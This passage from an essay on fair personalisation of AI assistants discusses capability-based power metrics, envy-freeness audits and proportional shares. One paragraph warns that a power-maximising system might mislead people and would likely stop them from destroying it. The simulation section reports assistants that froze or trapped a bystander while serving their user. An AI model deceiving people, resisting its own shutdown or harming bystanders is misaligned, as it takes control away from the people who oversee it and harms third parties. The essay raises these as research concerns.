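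A developer can't avoid this dispute, because testing what people can do with an assistant requires a list of tasks. If the developer's staff write the list, it will probably lean towards their own uses, such as programming. They could instead ask stakeholders to propose tasks, which is closer to Sen's approach. Nussbaum's ten capabilities are too general to test directly, but they would help the staff notice missing tasks, such as dealing with doctors or landlords.

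### Accuracy as a resource

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning draws on Rawls. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) points out that the common standard of "equal predictive accuracy" has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Lundgard argues that researchers treat accuracy much like a resource, since they write about "allocating" it across groups, and that Sen's objection to Rawls therefore applies to them too. It may apply with more force, because Rawls's primary goods cover much more of a person's life than accuracy does.

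Suppose a captioning system gets 5% of the words wrong for everyone. A hearing viewer can correct most of the mistakes by listening, but a deaf viewer has only the captions and may lose track of the lecture. Equally accurate captions therefore don't make the two viewers equally able to follow it.

The developer could keep accuracy as the measure and give deaf viewers more accurate captions. Lundgard finds this kind of reply inadequate because more resources don't remove stigma or exclusion, and people may find it demeaning to receive them as compensation for a disability. The reply seems good enough for captions, but to know how much more accuracy deaf viewers need, the developer has to find out what they can do with captions of a given accuracy, which means measuring capabilities.

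One clear advantage of resources such as income is that they are easy to check, whereas finding out what someone can really do takes a lot of information, some of it private. This matters because a measure of justice should be public, meaning that anyone can understand and check it, as well as sensitive to differences between people. Lundgard explains that defenders of resources doubt that one measure can be both. Capability theorists think the two aims are compatible.

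### Counting the goals a person could attain

A training process needs a number for capability. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, uses the value of the best outcome a person can reach. For example, Shiva and Jack have the same income and are equally happy drinking coffee at home. They both want to see a film at a cinema a mile away, but Shiva is disabled and could get there only at a substantial cost, if at all. Their current situations have the same value, but Jack has greater capability because his best achievable outcome has a higher value. This measure still depends on how much each person values the outcome, so it would give a low figure to someone like Chloe with expensive tastes.

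*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in August 2026, avoids this by counting attainable goals. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person would have what they want. The AI system considers a wide range of goals each person might have, without guessing which ones they actually have.

The calculation starts with one person and one goal. In a state $s$, the attainment capability $C$ is

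$$C(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ attains the goal}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state that doesn't}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. $C$ is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal if they try to, reduced for delay. If Chloe has one chance to get a correct letter in the next step, with a 60% probability of success, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $C$ is 0.54.

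The person's individual power $I$ combines all the possible goals:

$$I=\log_2 N,\qquad N=\sum_{g} C_g^{\zeta}$$

$N$ is an effective number of attainable goals. Someone who can choose any one of four goals and be certain of attaining it has $N=4$ and a power of 2 bits, equivalent to two free yes-or-no choices.

The exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1 so that reliable goals count for more. With $\zeta=2$, two certain goals give $N=2$ and 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give $N=4\times 0.25=1$ and 0 bits. With $\zeta=1$, both cases would give 1 bit.

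Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta=2$, partly for symmetry. If there are four possible outcomes and each is a goal, a person who can bring about any of them for certain has 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If the outcome is random whatever they do, each goal has a probability of ¼, and setting $\zeta=2$ gives −2 bits, which is as far below zero as full control is above it.

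### From individual power to a total

The last step combines the people:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}=-\log_2\sum_h N_h^{-\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that sets how averse the formula is to inequality. This is the power mean from the discussion of satisfaction in a different form. If $W_{-\xi}$ is the power mean of the $n$ people's effective numbers of goals, with exponent $-\xi$, then the sum on the right equals $n\,W_{-\xi}^{-\xi}$. Taking logarithms gives

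$$P=\xi\log_2 W_{-\xi}-\log_2 n$$

For a fixed number of people, $P$ and the power mean therefore rank outcomes in the same order. At $\xi=1$ the exponent is −1, and as $\xi$ grows the ranking approaches maximin. The exponent is always negative, the range in which Chloe got a larger share than Ana or Ben because of her low return. The term $-\log_2 n$ means that adding a person lowers $P$ unless that person has infinite power, so $P$ is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes.

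Suppose $\xi=1$ and there are two people, with powers of 2 bits and 1 bit. Then $P=-\log_2(0.25+0.5)=0.415$. Giving the stronger person one more bit raises $P$ to 0.678, while giving that bit to the weaker person instead raises $P$ to 1. However much power the stronger person gains, $P$ stays below 1, because the weaker person's term in the sum is still 0.5.

This also protects a person's last bit of power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, and the system could take away one person's bit, leaving that person with no choice at all, in order to give more power to $k$ others. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can make up for this loss if

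$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

The reason is that a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, while the $k+1$ people together added $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$ beforehand, which is at most 1 under this condition. At $\xi=1$, the protection holds against one other person. It fails against two if taking the person's last bit raises each of them from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting someone's last bit against a thousand others requires a $\xi$ of about 10, which is close to maximin.

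### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, many of which come from welfare economics.

| Axioms | Form they force |
|---|---|
| $C$ depends only on probabilities. It is 0 if the goal is out of reach and 1 only once the person has attained it. Before then it rises with the prospects in the next state. | $C$ is an expected value, up to two unknown transformations |
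| The labels of goals don't matter, more capability means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect the comparison, and unreachable goals add nothing | $I$ is an increasing function of a sum over goals |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, and equal discounting of all goals leaves rankings unchanged | Each term in the sum is $C^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta>1$ |
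| A person's powers in two unrelated settings add up | $I$ is a logarithm of the sum |
| Names don't matter, more power for anyone is better, people with equal power in two situations don't affect the comparison, and adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | $P$ is an increasing function of a sum over people |
| Equal discounting leaves rankings unchanged, and either transfers from stronger to weaker people are good or some losses are impossible to make up | Each term in the sum is $-2^{-\xi I}$, with $\xi>0$ |
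| With only one person, powers in unrelated settings add up | $P$ is minus a logarithm of the sum of $2^{-\xi I}$ |

The axioms don't fully determine $C$, and Heitzig and Potham say they pragmatically chose the simplest formula that fits. The axioms also don't fix $\gamma$, $\zeta$ or $\xi$, so designers still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

The axiom about transfers is stronger than it looks because it applies to bits, not numbers of goals. Suppose one person has 3 bits and can choose among eight goals, while another has 1 bit and can choose between two. Moving one bit to the weaker person gives them four goals each. This is an improvement under the axiom, even though the total falls from ten to eight. Anyone who thinks the total should matter more will reject the axiom and could end up with an exponent of zero or above. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to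 inequality may seem extreme, and appeal to the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

### When helping one person limits another

Giving one person more capability can harm someone else. In one of Parikh's examples, Sona offers to sell Ravi a car that cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him. At a price of $600, Ravi gains $300 and Sona gains $100. If Ravi gets a gun, he can take the car without paying, which leaves him $900 better off and Sona $500 worse off.

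An AI assistant can have this kind of effect without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that helps only the user. It measured what the user and the bystander could do by their empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. Empowerment is high if different actions lead to different states and zero if they all lead to the same one. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, other researchers had already trained assistants to maximise a single person's empowerment, usually approximating it because the exact value is hard to compute. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's metric, empowerment does not refer to goals.

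Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The assistant could move boxes that blocked some of the paths. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help reach it. They then counted the layouts where the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

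| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so the rates near 50% are hard to interpret. An assistant that ignored the bystander might leave it slightly less empowered than a random assistant would about half the time. But chance can't explain the 96% rate. That assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. Other assistants did less direct harm. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square, and another left the bystander trapped in a corner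 because freeing it did nothing for the user.

The two objectives led to significantly different results only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. Since the layouts were the same for both objectives, the difference must come from what the developers trained the assistant to do. More ability didn't always make things worse, because the assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when they could move any box than when they could only push and pull adjacent ones.

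In a separate trial with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective left the bystander with more empowerment than the user-only assistant did in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user did so significantly less often.

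A sum of bits, which corresponds to a power mean with exponent zero, gives no priority to the weaker person. In the earlier example with powers of 2 bits and 1 bit, one more bit raises the sum to 4 whoever gets it. A formula like $P$ would do more for a bystander who had less than the user, though the user would probably lose more. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a formula.

These results come from simulations without human participants. The simulated user and bystander followed planned paths and didn't learn to work around the assistant, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real assistants would get in people's way. They do make it plausible that a developer who measures only the user's capability will miss losses to other people.

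### Which Chloe gets more

To apply $P$ to Ana, Ben and Chloe, suppose the developer tests 100 tasks, ignores delay, and sets $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$. With $x$ units of effort, Ana's and Ben's versions succeed at each task with probability $\sqrt{x/100}$. Suppose also that Chloe's language has little data, so her version succeeds half as often for the same effort. Squaring the probabilities and adding the squares over all 100 tasks gives $N=x$ for Ana and Ben and $N=0.25x$ for Chloe.

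With 33.3 units each, Ana and Ben succeed at 58% of the tasks and Chloe at 29%. $P$ is highest when Chloe gets 50 units and the others get 25 each, which raises her success rate to 35% and lowers theirs to 50%. Dworkin's insurance scheme gave the same division, but here the division depends on the designers' choice of $\xi$.

The Chloe who likes polished prose gets 33.3 units, because she can do as much with her version as Ana can with hers. This is true even if the possible goals include an elegant letter with hand-checked references, since that letter is just as hard for Ana to get. The count doesn't depend on which of them wants it. However, this works only if the designers use the same goals for everyone, and the formula allows a different set for each person. If the developer asked Chloe what she wanted and listed only letters with perfect prose, her figure would fall and she would get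 extra effort for her expensive taste.

The Chloe who lies about her satisfaction also gets 33.3 units, because the calculation doesn't use ratings. To get more, she would have to pretend to fail at tasks.

| Why Chloe's figure is low | Units for Chloe | Units for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| She likes polished prose | 33.3 | 33.3 each |
| Her language has little data | 50 | 25 each |
| She is lying about her satisfaction | 33.3 | 33.3 each |

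The measure can also help the user who gets migraines from dense text, because she can't both read an answer and feel well afterwards. Doing both is a state of the world, so it can be one of the possible goals if the designers' model includes migraines.

A stakeholder with a serious disadvantage can still receive most of the effort. If Chloe's version succeeded only a tenth as often as Ana's for the same effort, $P$ would be highest when Chloe got 83 of the 100 units. Compared with an equal split, her success rate would rise from 6% to 9%, while Ana's and Ben's would each fall from 58% to 29%. Nussbaum's threshold would limit Chloe's claim to more effort if she could reach it, but not if no amount of effort would get her there.

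### What the designers must supply

The calculation for Chloe took the success rates as given. In Heitzig and Potham's method, the AI system works them out from a world model, a set of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, all of which the designers have to supply.

The world model predicts what will happen next, given everyone's actions. For the letter to the landlord, it would have to predict whether Chloe's heating gets repaired. Heitzig and Potham say that training such a model is difficult and leave that problem aside. Their paper contains proofs and small examples, and they plan to develop methods for larger problems in later work. The full objective combines $P$ over future times and uncertain outcomes, so the world model must also predict far ahead.

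Satisfaction scores lacked a natural zero point, and the set of goals creates a similar problem here. $C$ is a discounted probability, so a person's capability for any single goal lies between 0 and 1. But $N$ depends on how the designers divide up the goals. If they list each of Ana's goals in two versions, such as a formal and an informal letter, and list each of Chloe's only once, Ana's $N$ doubles. Her measured power rises by one bit although she can't do anything new, and Chloe then gets more effort because she appears worse off by comparison. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure and that people could manipulate it. Their alternative is to count every possible state as a goal, but the measure then depends on how finely the world model divides up the states.

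The behaviour model predicts what a person would do if they had a given goal, including their mistakes. It can affect how much choice people get. In one example, a person picks from a menu where each option leads to a different goal, and their choices are more reliable the higher a parameter $\beta$ is. The best number of options is then approximately

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\zeta=2$, this is about 19 options for someone with $\beta=3$ and 6 for someone with $\beta=2$. If the designers underestimate how well Chloe makes decisions, the system will offer her fewer options than she could use.

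Errors in any of these inputs could lead the system to favour actions that look empowering but aren't. Heitzig and Potham therefore have it prefer higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. Some of the behaviour they expect would be worrying even with correct inputs. The system might mislead people about each other's behaviour if this made them more likely to attain their goals. It would also probably let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help.

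Chloe would find it hard to check any of this, whereas she can check an equal budget by counting labels. A chatbot developer could instead ask people from each group to attempt the same tasks and publish how often they succeed. These observations would replace the world model and the behaviour model, although people might fail on purpose. Someone would still have to choose the tasks, and Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who that should be.

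## Checking whether anyone would prefer another person's version

If every stakeholder or group has a personalised version of the system, the developer can check for envy-freeness just by finding out whether anyone would rather have someone else's version. This doesn't require a list of resources or tasks.

### Comparing versions on one person's scale

Let $\pi_i$ be stakeholder $i$'s version of the system, and let $u_i(\pi_j)$ be the satisfaction that $i$ would get from $j$'s version. The versions are envy-free if

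$$u_i(\pi_i)\ \ge\ u_i(\pi_j)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Both sides are on the same person's scale. Multiplying all of $i$'s scores by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ therefore changes nothing:

$$a\,u_i(\pi_i)+b\ \ge\ a\,u_i(\pi_j)+b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i(\pi_i)\ \ge\ u_i(\pi_j)$$

Under maximin, the result depended on a constant in Chloe's reward model that her comparisons couldn't determine. That constant and her 0.25 both cancel in the envy-freeness check.

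Equitability requires everyone to be equally satisfied, $u_i(\pi_i)=u_j(\pi_j)$, so it depends on comparing scores between people. The maximin division is equitable because Ana, Ben and Chloe all score 16.7. If the developer multiplies Chloe's scores by four, her score rises to 66.7 and the division is no longer equitable, although everyone has the same version as before.

Equitability can also make people worse off without helping anyone. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of recommending music and films. One gave each user their best recommendations, and the other included a penalty for unequal satisfaction. The penalty lowered total satisfaction by 10% for music and 5% for films. It also created envy, because 61% of the music users and 13% of the film users would have gained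 more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, from someone else's recommendations. Without the penalty nobody felt envy, since everyone already had their own best recommendations. A recommender can give everyone their favourites because recommending a song to one user doesn't use it up, but training effort is scarcer.

### Envy-free classification

Economists have used envy-freeness to judge divisions of goods since the 1960s. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018) proposed it for machine learning in *Envy-Free Classification*. They use "classifier" to mean any rule that assigns people outcomes, such as adverts or credit card offers. An influential earlier definition of fairness required classifiers to treat similar people similarly, so somebody had to specify how similar any two people were. To check for envy-freeness, a developer instead needs to know people's preferences, which can be estimated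 from data such as clicks.

The developer usually has other aims too, such as keeping costs down, and wants the cheapest rule that causes no envy. Balcan and colleagues allow the rule to give each person a lottery over outcomes, because this can be far cheaper. Suppose a developer can serve Ana and Ben in a cheap way or an expensive way, and Ben envies nobody in either case. In the cheap way, Ana values her own version at 0.4 and Ben's at 0.6, so she envies him. In the expensive way, she values hers at 1 and Ben's at 0. A developer who must choose one way has to pay for the expensive one. A lottery that picks the expensive way one time in six also prevents envy, since Ana then expects a value of 0.5 from either version.

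This works well if the system draws again for every answer. If a single draw decides which version Ana keeps, she has a five-in-six chance of keeping one she likes less than Ben's, and she may not care that the lottery was fair.

A developer can usually question only a sample of users. Balcan and colleagues therefore define an approximate condition for the whole population, with satisfaction running from 0 to 1. A classifier $h$ is $(\alpha,\beta)$-envy-free if

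$$\Pr_{x,x'}\Big(u(x,h(x))\ <\ u(x,h(x'))-\beta\Big)\ \le\ \alpha$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two people drawn at random. In words, the chance that one random person envies another by more than $\beta$ is at most $\alpha$.

A rule that causes no envy in the sample may still cause envy among new people, depending on how the developer extends it. One method gives each newcomer whatever the most similar person in the sample got. This works if almost everyone has a close match, but the sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a person. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other method of extending an arbitrary rule avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. With ten features, their worst case still has substantial envy in at least 4% of pairs of people after the developer has sampled about 520,000 people.

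Much smaller samples are enough if the developer chooses from a limited family of rules. With 1,000 candidate rules, the developer needs to sample about 2,000 random pairs of users to be 95% confident that the share of envious pairs in the population is at most five percentage points higher than in the sample. This holds whichever rule the developer picks and however many users the system has. The main theorem extends the result to mixtures of rules from infinite families. The required sample then grows almost in proportion to the family's Natarajan dimension, which measures how many people's outcomes the family can vary independently.

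### What the tolerances let through

The tolerance $\beta$ makes the test depend on the scale of satisfaction again. If we divide the satisfaction figures by 100 to fit the range from 0 to 1, each unit of effort is worth 0.01 to Ana and 0.0025 to Chloe. Suppose they compare amounts of effort and the developer sets $\beta=0.05$. Ana's envy then counts only if someone gets over 5 units more than she does, while Chloe's counts only if the gap is over 20 units. A division that gives Chloe 20 units and the other two people 40 each therefore passes.

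The same would happen to anyone with a compressed scale, such as a user who rates everything between 4 and 6 out of 10. A developer could stretch each person's scores so that their worst version gets 0 and their best gets 1. But this is another convention for comparing people, and the exact condition can be checked without one.

A system can pass with tolerance $\alpha$ even when every member of a minority envies the majority. Suppose 5% of users would each prefer any majority user's version to their own, and nobody else envies anyone. A randomly chosen user then envies another randomly chosen user only 4.75% of the time, so the system passes at $\alpha=0.05$. A developer who cares about minorities should report envy for each group separately.

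### Auditing a recommender system

Recommender systems learn from what users do with the items they see, so they have little information about how much a user would like someone else's recommendations. Do and colleagues propose to find out by showing them. For one user, say Chloe, the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor picks some other users and keeps a range of plausible values for how much Chloe likes her own recommendations, and another range for each of the other users' recommendations.
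2. At each step, the auditor shows Chloe either one of her own recommendations or one that another user would have received in the same situation. Her response, such as a click, narrows the range for that source.
3. If the whole range for another user, say Ana, lies above the range for Chloe's own recommendations, the audit stops and reports envy.
4. If the top of Ana's range is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the bottom of Chloe's own range, the auditor drops Ana from the comparison. Once nobody is left, the audit reports that there is no envy greater than $\varepsilon$.

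If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the range for Chloe's own recommendations is 0.50 to 0.56, a range of 0.58 to 0.66 for Ana's would prove that Chloe envies Ana. A range of 0.45 to 0.53 for Ana's would rule out Chloe envying her by more than $\varepsilon$.

The auditor also limits how much worse Chloe's recommendations can get during the audit. Her average satisfaction must always stay above a set fraction of its usual level, such as 90%. When another unfamiliar recommendation might break this limit, the auditor shows her one of her own instead.

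Do and colleagues prove that with high probability, such as 95%, the verdict is correct and the audit stays within the limit. When the limit is loose, halving the gap between Chloe's own recommendations and the alternatives makes the audit roughly four times as long and about doubles her loss from it. The audit always ends because the two verdicts have different thresholds. It reports envy when it has evidence of any envy, and reports none when it has ruled out envy greater than $\varepsilon$. If both verdicts used the same threshold, the audit could run forever for a user exactly at that threshold.

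Checking every user against every other would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues also define a weaker standard. In their experiments, a user counts as envious if they would gain more than 0.05 from the recommendations of more than 10% of users, and the system passes if at most 10% of users are envious. The auditor then needs to compare only 41 users with 75 others each, even if the platform has a billion users. If more than 10% of users were envious, the chance that a random sample of 41 included none of them would be less than 1.4%.

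The experiments used listening histories from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens, with about 2,000 users each. No users took part; Do and colleagues filled in the missing preferences with a statistical model, treated the result as the truth, and trained recommenders on part of this data. The simplest recommender gave everyone the same items and so caused no envy. Slightly more complex ones caused envy because they personalised badly, but envy fell as they became more accurate. The audit improved recommendations on average for users affected by envy, but made recommendations slightly worse when there was none.

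The same procedure could work for assistants, but answers from Ana's version might reveal things about Ana. Do and colleagues assume that the auditor has already solved such privacy problems. They also assume that tastes and recommendations stay fixed during the audit, which is a stronger assumption for an assistant that updates its memory after each conversation.

### What audits of personalised models measure

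Evaluations of personalised reward models in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how well they predict each person's choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. The best reward model picked that answer 75.94% of the time.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how this accuracy varies between people. On one benchmark, a standard reward model predicted 57% of the choices of users with minority preferences and 88% of the majority's. Their training method raised these figures to 75% and 91%. They also reported the spread of accuracy across users and how steeply accuracy rises as a user's preferences become more common. These measures are closer to equitability than to envy-freeness, because they compare accuracy between people. They are useful for finding neglected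 groups, but a developer can predict Chloe's choices perfectly and still give her a version she likes less than Ana's.

Some researchers swap personal data between users to check whether personalisation is specific to each user. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's profile and personal model weights with another user's, and average performance fell. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual records in a user's history with similar records from other people. Both come close to an envy test, but they measure how well the system predicts what the user did, not which version the user prefers. Average performance can also fall even if some users would be better off with someone else's data.

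The closest experiment with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, one tuned to the participant, and one given a description of the participant. Both tuned models beat the other two, but individual tuning was only marginally better than pooled tuning. No participant tried a version tuned to someone else, though this would have been easy to add because the individually tuned model looks up each person's settings by user ID.

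If individual tuning adds so little, swapping versions may not matter much either. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) suggests that personalization has a larger effect. It estimated people's tastes from their votes between chatbot answers, and found that telling a model what the user likes would beat always using the most popular model 68% of the time. That figure comes from a statistical model of the voters. Kirk and colleagues asked people directly, but about a small model with 8 billion parameters.

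Personalisation can also make answers worse for some people. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who saw the user's true profile still preferred the answer written without it in 54.8% of comparisons. Answers that used the profile won 62.8% of the time for expressive users but only 38.1% for users who gave light responses. An envy test would miss this if everyone had a personalised version, because nobody would have a generic version for others to envy. A developer should therefore include the generic version among those being compared.

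### Which divisions Chloe and Ana would accept

If Ana, Ben and Chloe compare amounts of training effort, only an equal split is envy-free, because each of them can use more units and would prefer a larger share to their own. Balcan and colleagues found the same when the only outcomes are a good one and a bad one, such as getting a loan or being refused. Envy-freeness then requires giving everyone the same chance of a loan, including people who are unlikely to repay it. The researchers consider this unreasonable. An equal split of training effort is easier to defend.

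The result changes if people compare finished versions, because effort spent on Ana's version may not help Chloe much. Suppose Ana and Ben get equal amounts of effort, and a fixed share of the improvement made for one person carries over to anyone else who uses that person's version.

| Share that carries over | Units Chloe can have without causing envy |
|---|---|
| 100% | Exactly 33.3 |
| 80% | 28.6 to 38.5 |
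| 50% | 20 to 50 |
| 0% | 0 to 100 |

Chloe's 0.25 doesn't affect these ranges, since it applies equally to her version and Ana's. The Chloe who likes polished prose is probably in one of the middle rows, because she can use Ana's version even if she finds the style plain. Envy-freeness then rules out the plain average, which gives her nothing, and maximin, which gives her 66.7 units. It doesn't rank the divisions in between.

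The Chloe whose language has little data could be in the bottom row. If Ana's version works well only in English, Chloe wouldn't swap even a very bad version in her own language for it. She envies nobody even when no effort goes into her version, so the 50–50–0 division passes the test. This is a serious weakness, because the test does least for the people whose needs differ most from everyone else's.

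The developer could instead ask her whether she would rather have Ana's 50 units to spend on her own version. She would, so the 50–50–0 division fails this test. But this is again a comparison of effort, and it gets her only the equal split, with nothing extra for her language.

If Chloe lies by giving every version a low rating, it doesn't help her, because lowering all her ratings together doesn't change how she ranks the versions. But she could still pretend to prefer Ana's version.

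### Whether people accept envy-free shares

People who divide goods between others often care more about equal satisfaction than about envy. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe and gave them to four language models, 100 times each. One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money:

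| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose A gets good 1, B gets good 2 and C gets good 3. If B also gets the money, all three have a satisfaction of 45, but C envies A because C values A's good at 50. If C gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but satisfaction is 45 for A, 40 for B and 50 for C. In the original questionnaire, 55.1% of people chose the equal division and 12.7% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division 8% of the time and never chose this envy-free one.

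In another problem, without money, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal division, making it the most common choice. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. These results may not reflect the models' standards of fairness. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of options, GPT-4o chose perfect equality more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, suggests that the models had trouble working out equal divisions on their own.

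Recipients seem more favourable to envy-freeness than people who divide goods between others. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 150 people who imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Each person judged their own share in ten divisions. The table shows how often people and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted a share as fair.

| What the division guarantees | People | GPT-5.6-Terra |
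|---|---|---|
| Nobody envies anyone | 80.8% | 100% |
| Everyone gets at least a quarter of the total value, by their own valuation | 66.3% | 47.3% |
| Any envy would disappear if the envied person gave up one item | 39.2% | 4.2% |

How the question was asked also made a large difference. When Han and colleagues asked people directly whether their share was acceptable, they said yes 73% of the time. When people could instead swap with another pirate, they kept their share only 31% of the time. They were also less likely to accept their share when they could see how much the others valued theirs (47%, compared with 58%). A swap isn't always a sign of envy, though. When a swap would help another pirate but leave people worse off themselves, they made it 17% of the time.

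Most stakeholders would therefore probably accept their version if they didn't prefer anyone else's. Publishing everyone's satisfaction scores would probably lead to more complaints, because people could then see inequalities that envy-freeness allows. Approximate envy-freeness, which is all that a sample of users can establish, may be harder to defend. Fewer than half of the people accepted the pirates' one-item standard, although that is a different approximation from a small $\beta$.

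Language models would be poor substitutes for stakeholders in such a survey. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share and almost no approximately envy-free ones, while people disagreed about both. The human participants came mainly from the United States and Canada, and none of the pirates had a special need or a better claim to the treasure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept an envy-free division that leaves Chloe with a bad assistant because of her language.

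## Judging fairness when everyone shares one model

If Ana, Ben and Chloe all use the same model, the envy condition compares each person's satisfaction with itself. Every shared model therefore passes, even one that always writes in Ana's favourite style. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) illustrates this with a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian food, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Wherever they go, Alice would gain nothing by changing seats with Bob, because she would still be eating the same food. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) calls envy-freeness "only vacuously defined" for goods that everyone shares.

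Alice can still object if Bob chooses the restaurant every week. The substitutes for envy-freeness capture this kind of complaint by comparing what each person gets with what they could have had under a different shared outcome.

### A fair share for individuals and groups

A person's proportional share is $1/n$ of the satisfaction they would get if they alone made the decision, where $n$ is the number of people. An outcome $o$ is proportional if everyone gets at least that much:

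$$u_i(o)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\max_{o'}u_i(o')\quad\text{for all } i$$

A single dinner can't be proportional for Alice and Bob, because one of them gets nothing. If they are also going to see a film, Bob could choose the film and Alice the restaurant. A language model normally draws its replies at random, so the developer can also treat probability as the resource and divide it between different styles of reply.

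Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each like only one style, and each likes a different one. Ana's and Ben's satisfaction equals the probability that the model uses their style, while Chloe's is a quarter of the probability that it uses hers. Their highest possible satisfactions are 1, 1 and 0.25, so their proportional shares, a third of each, are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/12. To get these shares, each person needs their style at least a third of the time, so the model must use the three styles equally often. Chloe's factor of 0.25 doesn't affect this result because it scales both her satisfaction and her share. Adding a constant to her satisfaction would affect it, so Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, suggest first subtracting the lowest satisfaction each person could have.

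The proportional share does little to protect large groups. Suppose six of ten stakeholders want short replies and the other four each want a different style. A model that writes short replies 10% of the time and each of the other styles 22.5% of the time is proportional, because every stakeholder gets their preferred style at least 10% of the time, even though six of the ten want short replies.

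The core rules this out by applying the same idea to every group. An outcome $o$ is in the core if there is no group $S$ and alternative $o'$ for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(o')\ \ge\ u_i(o)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ in } S$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. For a group of one, this is the proportional share. For the whole population it is Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative helps someone without hurting anyone. *Fair mixing* (2017) gives a natural reading of the fraction: each person has $1/n$ of the decision-making power, and people can pool their shares. The six people who want short replies can claim 60% of the probability, and the others can claim 10% each, so only that division is in the core.

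### The harm ratio

Envy is a complaint about a particular person, and neither the proportional share nor the core accounts for such complaints. Ebadian and colleagues designed the harm ratio to include them.

They start from a case where people have separate shares and their satisfaction adds up across the things they own. If Ana envies Ben, his share is worth more to her than hers. Giving her both would more than double her satisfaction, and nobody except Ben would lose. This last description doesn't mention shares, so it also makes sense for a shared model. An outcome $o$ has a harm ratio of $\alpha$ if there are no two people $i$ and $j$ and no alternative $o'$ such that

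$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_i(o')>\alpha\,u_i(o)\quad\text{and}\quad u_k(o')\ge u_k(o)\ \text{ for everyone else}$$

A lower ratio is fairer, and the aim is a ratio of 1, at which nobody could more than double their satisfaction by lowering only one other person's.

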